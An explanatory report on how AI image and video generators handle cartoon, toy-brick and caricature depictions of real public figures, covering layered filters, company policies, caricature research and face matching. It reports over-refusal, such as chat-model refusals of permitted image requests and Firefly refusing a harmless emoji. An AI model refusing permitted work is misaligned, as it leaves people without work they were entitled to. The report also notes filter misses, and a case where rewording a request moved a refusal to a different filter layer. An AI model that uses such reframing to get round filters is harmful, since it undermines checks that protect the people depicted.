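# Cartoon, Toy and Caricature Depictions of Real Public Figures in AI Image and Video Safeguards

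## How image generators limit pictures of real people

AI image generators turn a written request, sometimes with an uploaded picture, into a new image. OpenAI, Google and the other companies that run the best-known generators limit the images users can make of real people, and they wrote many of those limits with photographs in mind. Suppose one user asks for a photograph of police arresting a serving head of government, and another asks for the same scene in toy bricks, with the politician's hair and suit copied in plastic. The arrest never happened, and anyone who follows the news would recognise the politician in either picture. Whether a safeguard should treat the two requests alike depends on the safeguard's purpose, and companies have answered differently over the years.

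A public figure is a person widely known through office, fame or public activity, and a likeness is any representation from which viewers can recognise a particular real person. The police photograph would be photorealistic, meaning that it looks as if a camera could have recorded it. If it could also pass as an authentic record of a real event, it is a deepfake. The toy-brick scene is a stylised depiction, which shows a recognisable person in a visibly non-photographic form, such as a cartoon, puppet or painting. A caricature is a stylised depiction that exaggerates a person's distinctive features. Satire and parody are defined by their purpose and can take any style. Satire uses ridicule to criticise people, institutions or conduct, while parody imitates a known work or person for comic or critical effect.

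Pictures much like these two circulated in 2026. On 3 January, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and users posted fake pictures of the event before the public had any real ones. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) traces one fake image of Maduro leaving an aircraft. A Portuguese party's official account shared it, several online outlets presented it as a real photo, and a single Spanish post of it drew 2.6 million views. Three months later, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a pro-Iran group published AI-made videos in the style of the Lego films, which could not be mistaken for camera footage. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) describes one in which a toy President Trump falls into a bullseye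 made of the "Epstein files". Pro-Iran memes of this sort collected millions of views, though their influence is unclear.

A safeguard meant only to stop people mistaking invented events for real ones can allow toy-brick depictions of real people. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), a philosophical paper, draws a similar distinction without relying on deception. It argues that a caricature expresses something about its subject, whereas a deepfake simulates the subject's presence, and that people have authority over simulations of themselves but not over other people's drawings of them. On this view, a deepfake wrongs the person even when no viewer believes it, while a crude cartoon of a politician in embarrassing invented scenes is permissible. The argument concerns authority over one's image, so particular cartoons may still be objectionable on other grounds, such as hatred or sexual humiliation.

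### How a generator comes to depict a known person

Image generators learn from large collections of captioned images. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3, released in 2023, on images and captions from public and licensed sources, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company's published account of the model's risks and safeguards. During training, the model learns to connect the words in captions with what appears in the pictures. If many captions name the same politician, it links that name to the politician's face without anyone programming the link. It learns what toy bricks look like in the same way, from other pictures, and can then combine the two. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from visual noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. The generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, much as a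 chatbot builds a sentence.

Image generators depict a named person more accurately when that person appears more often in their training data. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) compared generated faces of politicians with training photographs, using three versions of the open model Stable Diffusion. The similarity was close to zero for people with few training images and rose with the number of images. In a test reported in CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), Meta's and xAI's generators both produced inaccurate depictions of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York. This was probably due to a shortage of training images, since Mamdani had become widely known only that year.

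Image generators can produce a real person's face even when the prompt doesn't name them. Outside testers of DALL·E 3 found that suggestive descriptions could produce known public figures, and an early version sometimes produced one when the request mentioned nobody in particular. An uploaded photograph supplies the face itself, so it works for a neighbour as well as a senator. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the programmer Simon Willison described uploading a selfie and getting back a recognisable picture of himself with a grizzly bear at his shoulder.

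### The layers of protection

A request to a commercial service passes through several checks, any of which can stop it. In ChatGPT, the user talks to a language model, which can refuse the request instead of calling the image generator. Refusing at this stage avoids the computation needed to generate an image, but the chat model also refuses some requests that OpenAI's own rules allow, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that, on test conversations written by outside testers to probe the safeguards, the later filters alone kept violating images out 95.5% of the time. Adding the chat model's refusals raised that to 97.1%, but it also raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts modelled on real use, over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

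The next safeguard is the prompt check, which filters requests before the generator makes an image. The crudest kind looks for forbidden words. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make 50 images of Donald Trump's imagined arrest and escape from jail, some of which reached millions of viewers. Poynter (2023) reported Higgins's account that Midjourney then banned him and blocked requests containing the word "arrested". A word block applies regardless of style or subject, so it stops a toy-brick version of Trump's arrest as well as one that looks like a news photograph, and it also stops a drawing of a Victorian pickpocket being arrested. Newer prompt checks use trained classifiers or language models, which can take the rest of the sentence into account.

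Uploaded pictures need a separate check. For the 2025 launch, OpenAI built a classifier, mainly to protect children, that sorted each upload by whether it showed no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it found 99% of the photorealistic people, and about 90% of the images it flagged as containing one did. The classifier itself distinguishes photographs from drawings, so an uploaded cartoon of a prime minister belongs in the group with no photorealistic person.

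The output check inspects the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's version is a model that takes in both text and images and that the company trained to reason about its content policies. An output check can catch a real person's face even when the wording of the request didn't identify the person, but only if it recognises the face.

OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (21 April 2026) shows how much each layer of checks contributes. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images, generated pictures from them, and had an automated grader decide by a consensus of ten judgements which pictures broke its policy. It then measured how many of those pictures the checks would have stopped. The system also has a "thinking mode", which lets it reason and search the web before it generates an image.

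| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught at the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught at the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the prompt check alone would have let 156 bad images through and the image check alone 87, while together they let through 27. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture where it can, so that mode produced far fewer bad images, but the checks missed a larger share of them. OpenAI's headline figure is that about 99% of outputs were safe in either mode. Every harmless picture counts as a success in that figure, so it is a poor measure of how well the filters work.

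OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes two changes made by September. Language models now carry out the policy check before generation, a job done by safety classifiers in April. The uploaded image and the prompt are also analyzed together, since an innocent portrait and an innocent-sounding instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit. OpenAI again tested with prompts written to cause violations. Forbidden images got through in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases for the two new models, against 1.64% for Images 2.0, differences small enough to be chance. In the political category the rates were 0.35%, 0.71% and 1.06%, or one, two and three images in a set of 282. In both cards, OpenAI names "heightened realism" as the new danger, since it could make deepfakes more convincing.

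Google has a similar arrangement. In its developer documentation, Google Cloud describes refusal by the model, a filter on the prompt and a filter on the output. There are separate error codes for celebrities detected in the prompt and in the output.

The layers do not always act together, as *VisualErase* (2026), a study on removing concepts from image models, found that same September. For the study, a GPT-based image service was asked to disguise the face in a photograph of Taylor Swift. The service accepted the first request but rejected the result at the output stage. When the task was described as face de-identification, the service rejected the request at the input stage, under a public-figure category. Two attempts are only anecdotal evidence, but they show how a change of description can move a refusal from one layer to another. The filters also blocked an edit meant to make a public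 figure less recognisable.

### From a ban to an opt-out

In its early rules for DALL·E, reproduced in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), OpenAI told users not to attempt images of public figures. To prevent deepfakes, the company also barred them from uploading any realistic face, including their own.

With DALL·E 3 in October 2023, OpenAI tried to enforce the ban by technical means. It had examined more than 100,000 requests from an early trial and found about 3,500 images with public figures in them, under 2.6% of the total. It responded with refusals by ChatGPT, a longer blocklist of names, and an output classifier. ChatGPT already rewrote each request into a fuller description before passing it to the generator, and OpenAI also had it remove the names of public figures at that stage. This applied to paintings as well as photographs. In one published example, a request for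 a digital painting of LeBron James as a jockey became a request for one of an unnamed professional basketball player as a jockey. ChatGPT also removed Nelson Mandela's name from a request for an "artistic take" on him, while keeping the artistic treatment.

OpenAI tested the changes on two sets of 500 prompts. In the first set, which was made up of artificial requests for public figures, the early version had produced a public figure in 2.5% of images, and the changed version produced none. The second set used difficult prompts from the trial. About 0.7% still produced a public figure, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system refused 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures of nobody famous. OpenAI did not report separate rates for paintings or cartoons. The changes also limited legitimate uses, since a teacher who wanted a picture of Mandela for a history lesson would have received one of someone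 else.

In March 2025 OpenAI dropped the ban and let its new generator depict adult public figures. The safeguards that already covered edits to photographs of people, such as those against erotic and hateful images, still applied. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI said it made the change to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

Any rule that specifically protects public figures requires someone to decide who counts as one. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, did not want the company to judge who is "important enough", and preferred an opt-out list that lets anyone the models can depict decide for themselves. Jang also defended the general move away from blanket refusals, arguing that people inside AI companies easily imagine the worst use of a meme but seldom count the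 jokes and ideas that a ban prevents, so broad restrictions feel safer to them than they are. Jang expected some people to see the change as a lowering of safety standards, but disagreed. The argument against broad restrictions is fair, but the opt-out leaves it to the people depicted to learn that the list exists and fill in a form.

Google followed later that year. Its *New in Gemini* had ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people in August 2024. After an October 2025 release, Columbia University's Tow Center found that Gemini would make realistic images of Joe Biden, Trump and Taylor Swift, among others, and CJR concluded that the policy seemed to have shifted. By contrast, OpenAI's video app Sora, released that autumn, largely blocked depictions of public figures unless they had volunteered their likeness. OpenAI attributed the difference from ChatGPT to the realism of Sora's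 video and audio. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran election-disinformation tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.

### Three meanings of "gap"

Suppose an image generator refuses to make a photorealistic picture of a public figure being arrested but makes the same scene in toy bricks. Calling this a gap in the safeguards can mean three things, which call for different responses.

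A rule on pictures of real people may not cover stylised images. Google's 2024 rule concerned photorealistic people, and Google Cloud still defines its celebrity filter as one that detects a photorealistic representation. A filter built to that definition works as intended when it allows a toy-brick version of a public figure, so blocking such images would require changing the rule.

Or there may be a filter miss, where the rule covers the toy-brick politician but the checks fail to recognise the request or the finished picture as a violation. Of the three meanings, only this one is a technical failure. The DALL·E 3 policy aimed to keep out any image of a public figure, so a cartoon president that reached the user would have been a miss.

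The third possibility is that the provider considered stylised images and deliberately allowed them. OpenAI's 2025 rules generally allow violence in artistic or fictional settings and aim to prevent graphic photorealistic violence in some contexts. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, includes a rule about cases similar to the opening example. It bars images of arrests that never took place and of public figures in fabricated situations, but allows clearly fictional scenes with obvious disclaimers. The rule doesn't specify whether toy bricks make a scene clearly fictional or whether they can replace the disclaimer, so whoever applies it has to decide.

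The same picture can therefore be a failure in one product and correct behaviour in another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests how image filters handle this by having them judge celebrity likenesses under several policies, including one for a stock-photo business and one for a parody-friendly creative assistant. If a generator returns the toy-brick arrest image, a tester cannot tell which kind of gap produced it without knowing the provider's rule.

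Once the rule is known, the useful measure is the style difference, which is the failure rate on stylised requests minus the failure rate on matched photorealistic requests. The published system cards do not include the data needed to calculate it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported results by policy area but not by drawing style. It grouped fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and jailbreak attempts in a category called "Other".

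## What company rules say about realistic and stylised likenesses

Every rule about pictures of people has a trigger, the feature of a request or picture that makes the rule apply. Photorealism triggers Google Cloud's celebrity filter, and any recognisable likeness triggered OpenAI's old DALL·E 3 ban. Other rules depend on whether the prompt includes a name, whether the person consented, or whether the user means to deceive. Companies often combine triggers in one sentence, so whether a rule covers cartoons depends on a few words in that sentence.

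Two requests show how the rules differ. One is for the toy-brick arrest of a serving head of government. The other appears in a complaint on Adobe's support forum, *Refine your content policies, please* (2024). A user called wallander had asked Firefly, Adobe's image generator, for an emoji with Donald Trump's hair, and was told that the request did not meet Adobe's content requirements. Wallander thought an AI should be able to tell a silly request from a malicious deepfake. The hair is the emoji's only individual feature, so the emoji is a likeness only if viewers can recognise Trump from the hair alone, as many probably could.

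### OpenAI's usage policies

OpenAI's policies are spread across several documents. The usage policies set rules for people who use its products, and the system cards describe what the filters are meant to block. The Model Spec describes how the models should behave, so it is relevant to refusals by the chat model.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using a person's likeness, "including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Because "including" introduces an example, a likeness need not be photorealistic, and a toy-brick politician can qualify. The authenticity condition still excludes most stylised pictures, since nobody will mistake a toy-brick scene for a recording. A fake photograph of a politician being arrested could easily pass as real, so the clause covers it unless the politician consented.

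However, OpenAI does not define authenticity there, and viewers can also be wrong about where a picture came from. If someone falsely released a toy-brick film under a ministry's logo, viewers would know that no camera had recorded the events but would still be mistaken about who made the film. The mention of voice also matters because a puppet with a convincing copy of a politician's voice could mislead people about what the politician said.

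OpenAI's policies also forbid harassment, defamation, impersonation, political campaigning and election interference, with no condition about style. Making the toy-brick arrest picture for a campaign therefore breaks the policies, but making it to amuse friends probably does not. The picture is identical in both cases, so an output check cannot tell them apart, and the prompt may not mention a campaign either.

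The rules can also depend on whether the user starts from a photograph or a text prompt. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Under that wording, a user needs the politician's permission to turn a press photograph of them into toy bricks, but not to generate the same scene from words, so long as the picture is not used to impersonate, harass or intimidate someone. OpenAI's upload classifier cannot detect whether the person in a picture gave permission, so the consent rule relies on users to obey it.

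OpenAI's usage policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so outside researchers may break these policies if they submit one scene in many styles to find out which ones OpenAI allows.

### How far the word "photorealistic" reaches

In the March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI said it was "not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures" and did not limit this to any particular style. The addendum therefore allows both test requests, unless the politician has opted out.

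OpenAI treats public figures who are minors differently, and said it would seek to block "photorealistic images" of them. The block covers a generated photograph of a fifteen-year-old tennis champion holding a trophy, but not a cartoon of the same moment. OpenAI did not state in the addendum that such cartoons are acceptable. It also used the word "photorealistic" in its rule on graphic violence and in its rule on uploads, which barred edits to images of "photorealistic children".

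Several restrictions in the same document are not limited to photorealistic images. OpenAI aimed to prevent "erotic or sexually exploitative imagery", extremist propaganda, pictures that promote self-harm, and visual instructions for weapons or theft. A cartoon that sexualises the tennis champion is therefore as forbidden as a photograph. The current usage policies also prohibit shaming or stigmatising "the body type or appearance of minors", which bears directly on caricature because caricaturists exaggerate appearance. A drawing that mocks the champion's ears could break that rule even if it falls outside the block on photorealistic images. An affectionate drawing might not break it.

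Sorting by style makes sense if the danger is that viewers will believe a false scene. It makes less sense if the concern is strangers using a child's likeness in their pictures, since a cartoon can do that too. The addendum doesn't explain why its rule for young public figures covers only photorealistic images.

One restriction made some drawn images harder to get than realistic ones. OpenAI added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, as a cautious response to the creative community's concerns. Its system would therefore have produced a photorealistic image of a head of government at a desk, but refused to show the same politician as drawn by a particular living cartoonist. That refusal would have been due to the cartoonist's style, so it isn't evidence that the rules protected the politician's likeness.

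OpenAI's own tests suggest that rules which depend on context are harder to apply. On conversations written by outside testers, the complete set of safeguards let violating output through in 2.1% of cases for erotic content, with over-refusal at 11.6%. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the figures were 4.8% and 20.5%. The safeguards therefore did worse on both measures in the category where OpenAI allows fiction and art but not every realistic version. However, the two sets held different prompts, 364 in one and 1,266 in the other, and the violent, abusive or hateful set may have contained more difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to separate bullying from self-deprecating humour, and that some abuse would be apparent only to the person receiving it. The same problem applies to many caricatures, since a drawing that passes a filter may refer to something only its victim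 understands.

The newer system cards do not settle how the rules apply to stylised likenesses. In April 2026 OpenAI stated that deepfakes of real people, places and events violate its usage policies. This confirms the ban on the photographic version of the arrest, but the treatment of the toy-brick version still depends on the addendum and the authenticity clause.

### What the Model Spec adds

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to honour users' requests unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts with them. Where a document sets a default like this, the absence of a rule favours the user. The same inference is unsafe for a list of prohibited uses, because the company may have other rules elsewhere.

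The Spec ranks its instructions by authority. The highest, called root-level, bind the model whatever a user or developer asks. They include bans on hateful content about protected groups and on sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real". The rule against erotica and extreme gore ranks one step lower, at a level that OpenAI can adjust for particular products. It covers text, sound and pictures, with exceptions for contexts such as art and news. OpenAI also drew a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes. A general rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals ranks lower still, and a user can override it with an explicit instruction if no other principle conflicts.

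This ranking affects which kinds of ridicule are allowed. In one of the Spec's examples, a short, balding professor asks the model for insulting jokes about himself, and the correct response is to make them. Hair and height are not protected characteristics. The example is not an exact match for a politician turned into an emoji, because the politician has not asked for the joke, but an emoji with recognisable hair is also much milder than an insult. The root-level ban would apply to a caricature that mocks the politician's religion or disability, whatever its style.

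OpenAI's rule for political material depended on the intended audience. It allowed content for a "broad audience", including content about a specific politician, and barred content designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups. Under this rule, a toy-brick depiction of an arrest is acceptable if it is meant for a general audience. If the user wants it designed to exploit young voters' economic fears, the model should decline, as it should for a photographic version.

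The Spec also treats disguised banned content, for example in code or another language, the same as content given openly. Applied to pictures, that principle would stop a user from obtaining sexual content about a child by asking for a cartoon. It would not extend a rule against deceptive realism to a cartoon of the arrest, because drawing the arrest as a cartoon removes the realism that the rule bans.

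OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values and explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with the basic red lines unchanged, so the October 2025 wording is probably still a rough guide to the present approach. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A recognisable politician in a fictional-looking but damaging scene is a difficult case, and a model relying on judgement may decide it inconsistently.

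### Sora 2 and the consent rule

OpenAI applied a much broader rule to video. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company did not support text-to-video generation of public figures when it launched the video generator in September 2025. It also said it would block "generations that include real people", except users who had agreed through the app's cameo feature, which let them control the use of their likeness.

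Neither restriction mentions photorealism, though elsewhere in the same card OpenAI restricted uploaded images that featured "a photorealistic person". A user could therefore upload a drawing of the head of government without breaking the upload rule and still have the resulting video blocked. On the ordinary reading, a named politician in toy bricks is a depiction of a public figure, so the toy-brick arrest was off limits. The objection that a video of plastic bricks does not "include" a real person is weak for the arrest, because a separate rule covers public figures. It is stronger for an animated emoji that resembles Trump only in its hair.

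A blanket rule against depicting public figures is broader than needed to address concerns about realistic video and sound. Companies may favour it because the filter then doesn't have to assess whether a half-realistic animation is realistic enough to block.

Despite the rule, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and on 20 October 2025 OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) presented the outcome as an end to celebrity likenesses and voices in the app, but OpenAI had already committed in the September card to blocking them. The Cranston videos look like filter failures, which called for better enforcement more than a new rule. The card reports test results for six kinds of content, from self-harm to political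 persuasion, but none measures how often public figures appeared without consent.

OpenAI published a further overview of Sora 2's safeguards on 23 March 2026. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, every video carried visible and invisible marks of its origin. These marks apply to toy-brick films as well as realistic ones. They could correct a false belief about who or what made a film, but they do not make its contents less insulting.

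### Google's separate standards

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars users from impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". This is narrower than OpenAI's authenticity clause because it depends on the user's purpose, while OpenAI's clause requires only that people could be confused. Someone who makes a realistic picture of a fake arrest as a private joke, not meant to fool anyone, could break OpenAI's rule but not Google's. Google's wording also exempts clearly labelled pictures. The toy-brick arrest and the emoji are unlikely to count as deceptive impersonation, however the rule is read.

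A far broader line in the same policy lists harassment, bullying and "the insulting of others" among harmful activities. Taken literally, the last item would cover most political caricature in any medium. Google probably does not intend a ban that wide, but the list does not define an insult. A toy-brick arrest that implies the politician is a criminal could be read as an insult or as political commentary. The emoji is a milder case, but it is also hard to say whether its joke about hair is an insult.

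The third mention of consent is on a Google help page about enforcement, which gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of the privacy violations Google looks for. "Someone's image" may mean an existing photograph of the person or any picture in which they are recognisable. Only the broader meaning would cover a generated image of a politician as a toy brick figure.

Google Cloud has its celebrity filter, but the public image generator Nano Banana Pro, released in Gemini in November 2025, had no published policy of blocking public figures. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested it for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They submitted 30 false claims, nine of them involving public figures, and received a realistic picture every time. Asked about its safeguards, Gemini replied that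 it had guardrails against knowingly generating false information on matters of public interest. A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of what they are, and in this case its behaviour contradicted the description.

These results also show that a product's behaviour does not establish what its company's rules permit. Google's general policy forbids misleading claims about democratic processes when the user means to deceive. That policy applied to Nano Banana Pro throughout, but the generator still produced such pictures. Meta's and xAI's generators both attempted to depict Zohran Mamdani in CJR's 2025 test, so no block on his name stopped those requests. Whether either company's rules allow the two test requests, in photographs or in toy bricks, remains undetermined.

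### Blocks on particular names

A block on a name applies to images in any style. Ahead of the 2024 US presidential election, Midjourney refused all requests for images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, according to an earlier NewsGuard audit cited by Chomnalez and Rubinson. The block therefore covered a toy-brick scene of the serving US president, then Biden, being arrested, and by its terms it would also cover an emoji that the user described as Trump's. It did not cover the same toy-brick scene with the French president. The block was for a particular election and is not evidence of Midjourney's position in late 2026.

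A similar trigger seems to have made Firefly refuse the emoji. Two volunteers answered wallander's complaint on the forum. One said that, under Adobe's terms, Firefly is not trained on public figures, in order to prevent misuse. That would explain a poor likeness, but wallander was refused a picture altogether, which suggests a check on the prompt. The other volunteer, who stressed that the views were personal and not Adobe's, thought the refusal had little to do with parody or deepfakes. This volunteer argued that users cannot generate images of Trump "in any form" because Adobe wants businesses to use Firefly without fear of legal claims.

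The explanation is plausible, and it makes the refusal less foolish than wallander thought. An advertiser who prints a celebrity's cartoon on a cereal box may face a legal claim even though every shopper knows it is a cartoon. A company that wants to protect its customers from such claims therefore has reason to refuse likenesses in any style. This also blocks people like wallander, whose joke carried no such commercial risk. Still, the evidence is one refusal from 2024 and a volunteer's explanation of it. Firefly would probably have refused a toy-brick image of Trump being arrested too, but the forum thread does not show how Adobe treats politicians in general or what its filters do now.

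### The two requests under each rule

The table shows the result under each rule alone. "Undetermined" means that the wording supports more than one answer or does not address the case. A result under one document does not override a ban in another, so a picture that is acceptable under OpenAI's addendum can still break its usage policies.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deciding words | Toy-brick arrest | Emoji with politician's hair |
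|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | Likeness without consent, plus possible confusion; separate bans on certain uses | "could confuse authenticity" | Undetermined: outside the likeness clause if its source is clear, but banned for campaigning or harassment | Undetermined: same conditions, with little risk of confusion |
| OpenAI, image addendum, March 2025 | Type of content; photorealism for some restrictions | "not blocking" adult public figures | Allowed, unless the person has opted out | Allowed, unless the person has opted out |
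| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 text | Type of content and intended audience | "broad audience" | Allowed for a general audience; banned if designed to manipulate a particular group | Allowed |
| OpenAI, Sora 2, September 2025 | Real person's identity, without consent | "include real people" | Banned | Undetermined: hair alone may not amount to a real person |
| Google, prohibited uses | Intent to deceive; insult or harassment | "in order to deceive"; "the insulting of others" | Undetermined: not deceptive, but possibly insulting | Undetermined: not deceptive, and only mildly mocking |
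| Google Cloud, celebrity filter | Photorealistic likeness of a celebrity | "photorealistic" | Undetermined: outside the filter, which is not a permission | Undetermined: outside the filter |
| Midjourney, 2024 election block | Named person | All requests for Biden or Trump | Banned for those two; undetermined for others | Banned for those two; undetermined for others |
| Adobe Firefly, as reported in 2024 | Apparently a name | "in any form" (a volunteer's words) | Undetermined, though a refusal is likely for Trump | Refused for Trump |

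The emoji is less harmful than the toy-brick arrest by any ordinary standard, yet it is the one with a documented refusal. The arrest picture is acceptable under two of OpenAI's documents, even though it implies that a politician committed a crime. These results don't contradict each other, because the rules have different aims. Adobe's rule appears to address the commercial use of a famous person, and OpenAI's authenticity clause addresses mistaken belief. Neither depends on how much a picture hurts or damages the person in it. The rules on harassment and insult come closest to covering that harm, but their wording leaves the most to the judgment of whoever applies them.

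## Why people recognise a cartoon face that a filter may miss

People who follow the news can recognise a politician from a few pen strokes, or from a toy-brick figure with two dots for eyes and a mouth printed on yellow plastic. Whether a picture is recognisable is separate from whether it is realistic. A sharp photograph of a senator taken from behind is fully realistic but may not identify anyone. Recognising particular people in any style is hard for a filter because most face-recognition software was trained on photographs.

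### What a caricature exaggerates

On the standard account, a caricaturist exaggerates whatever separates a face from the average one. If m is the average face and f is the individual face, the caricature c is

c = m + k(f − m), with k greater than 1.

Each face here is a list of measurements, such as the positions of the eye corners and the tip of the nose, and the formula applies to each one. Suppose the average mouth is 50 millimetres wide and a senator's is 60. With k at 1.5, the caricature's mouth is 65 millimetres wide. A nose of average length stays the same at any k, because there is no difference to multiply. Setting k to 1 reproduces the real face, and a k between 0 and 1 produces an "anticaricature", which looks more average than the real face. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2014) describes the same idea geometrically, as a line that runs from the average face through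 the real one to the caricature.

The formula changes a face's shape but not its colour, texture or medium. Benson and Perrett (1991), in *Perception and recognition of photographic quality facial caricatures*, applied it to photographs of seven famous people, exaggerating their features by 16, 32 or 48%, and the results still had the quality of photographs. A toy-brick figure, by contrast, changes the medium completely and, because such figures share one moulded head, discards most of the face's shape. The likeness then depends on hair, clothes and a printed expression, which the formula does not cover.

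### How well people recognise exaggerated faces

Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, tested the account with Brennan's computer program. The program drew each face as 37 lines through 169 points traced from a photograph. It then moved every point away from its position in an average face of the same sex to make a caricature, or towards it to make an anticaricature. Twenty graduate students in Stanford's psychology department tried to name 18 people they knew from there. Each student saw six faces as accurate drawings, six as caricatures with k at 1.5, and six as anticaricatures with k at 0.5, and had up to a minute per face.

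Exaggeration made the students faster at recognising faces but not more reliable. Correct answers took an average of 3.2 seconds for a caricature, 6.4 for an accurate drawing and 12.3 for an anticaricature. Accuracy was 33% for caricatures, 38% for accurate drawings and 27% for anticaricatures, and these differences were not statistically significant. One participant, an amateur artist, named every caricature but only half of the anticaricatures.

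The low accuracy shows how much is lost in a line drawing without shading, hair colour or hair texture. Rhodes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people recognised famous faces from 90% of photographs, 47% of detailed line drawings and 23% of outlines. However, once the students learned whom a drawing represented, they almost always saw the resemblance. A caption can therefore make a weak likeness convincing, and a filter that checks only the face has less information than a viewer who also reads the caption.

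Familiarity with a person also affects which drawings look most like them. In a second experiment, 20 undergraduates who did not know the people judged the drawings against photographs, either side by side or from memory after studying the photograph for a minute. They rated the accurate drawings as the best likenesses. Students who knew the people preferred a likeness exaggerated by about 16% on average. Public figures are familiar to large audiences, so the results for familiar faces are more relevant here.

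Rhodes and colleagues considered two explanations for the faster recognition. Memory may store familiar faces in exaggerated form, or it may store them accurately and a caricature may bring the right person to mind quickly because it resembles fewer other people. They leaned towards exaggerated memory, since the advantage disappeared for strangers. Later results are mixed. *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes*, which reviews several such experiments, reports that people recognise caricatures as well as accurate images, or better. *The Caricaturing and Prototype Effect on Famous Face Identification* found that exaggerating photographs of famous people by 30% or 60% did not make them better likenesses. Those exaggerations are well above 16%, so the findings may not conflict. What matters most for a safeguard is that people can still recognise a familiar face after a good deal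 of exaggeration, whether or not the exaggeration helps.

The emoji with Donald Trump's hair is a harder case. A 1979 experiment, which Rhodes and colleagues also cite, found that people identify famous faces more accurately from the eyes, nose and mouth than from the hair and outline, so hair alone may not make a likeness. But Trump's hair is very far from the average, and according to the caricature account, such features identify a person best.

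### How face matching works

Face-recognition software first finds the face in a picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and other features sit in standard positions. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. During training, the network learns to give similar vectors to pictures of the same person and different vectors to pictures of different people. In *AIFR*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a version of ArcFace, a widely used matcher, that converts a face image of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers.

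To compare two faces, the software usually computes the cosine similarity of their vectors, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. It multiplies the vectors' corresponding numbers, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software treats the faces as the same person's. *StyleID* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.3 to 0.5 as the usual range for that threshold.

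An invented example, with three numbers for each picture, shows how a cartoon can fail this test. The first two numbers encode who the person is, and the third encodes the picture's style. A photograph of Anna is (1, 0, 0), and a cartoon of her is (1, 0, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1. The lengths are 1 and about 3.16, so the similarity is 1 / (1 × 3.16), or about 0.32. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the software does not recognise Anna in the cartoon. The table adds two other people, Ben and Carla.

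| Pair | Vectors | Similarity | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's photo and Anna's cartoon | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) | 0.32 | Missed match |
| Anna's cartoon and Ben's photo | (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | Correctly rejected |
| Anna's photo and Carla's photo | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0) | 0.45 | Correctly rejected |
| Anna's cartoon and Ben's cartoon | (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) | 0.90 | False match |

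The cartoon is still closer to Anna's photograph than to Ben's, so it retains information about her identity. The software misses it only because the threshold is too high. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the cartoon, but the software would then also mistake Carla for Anna. Comparing cartoons with other cartoons would not solve the problem either, because their shared style makes Anna and Ben look almost identical.

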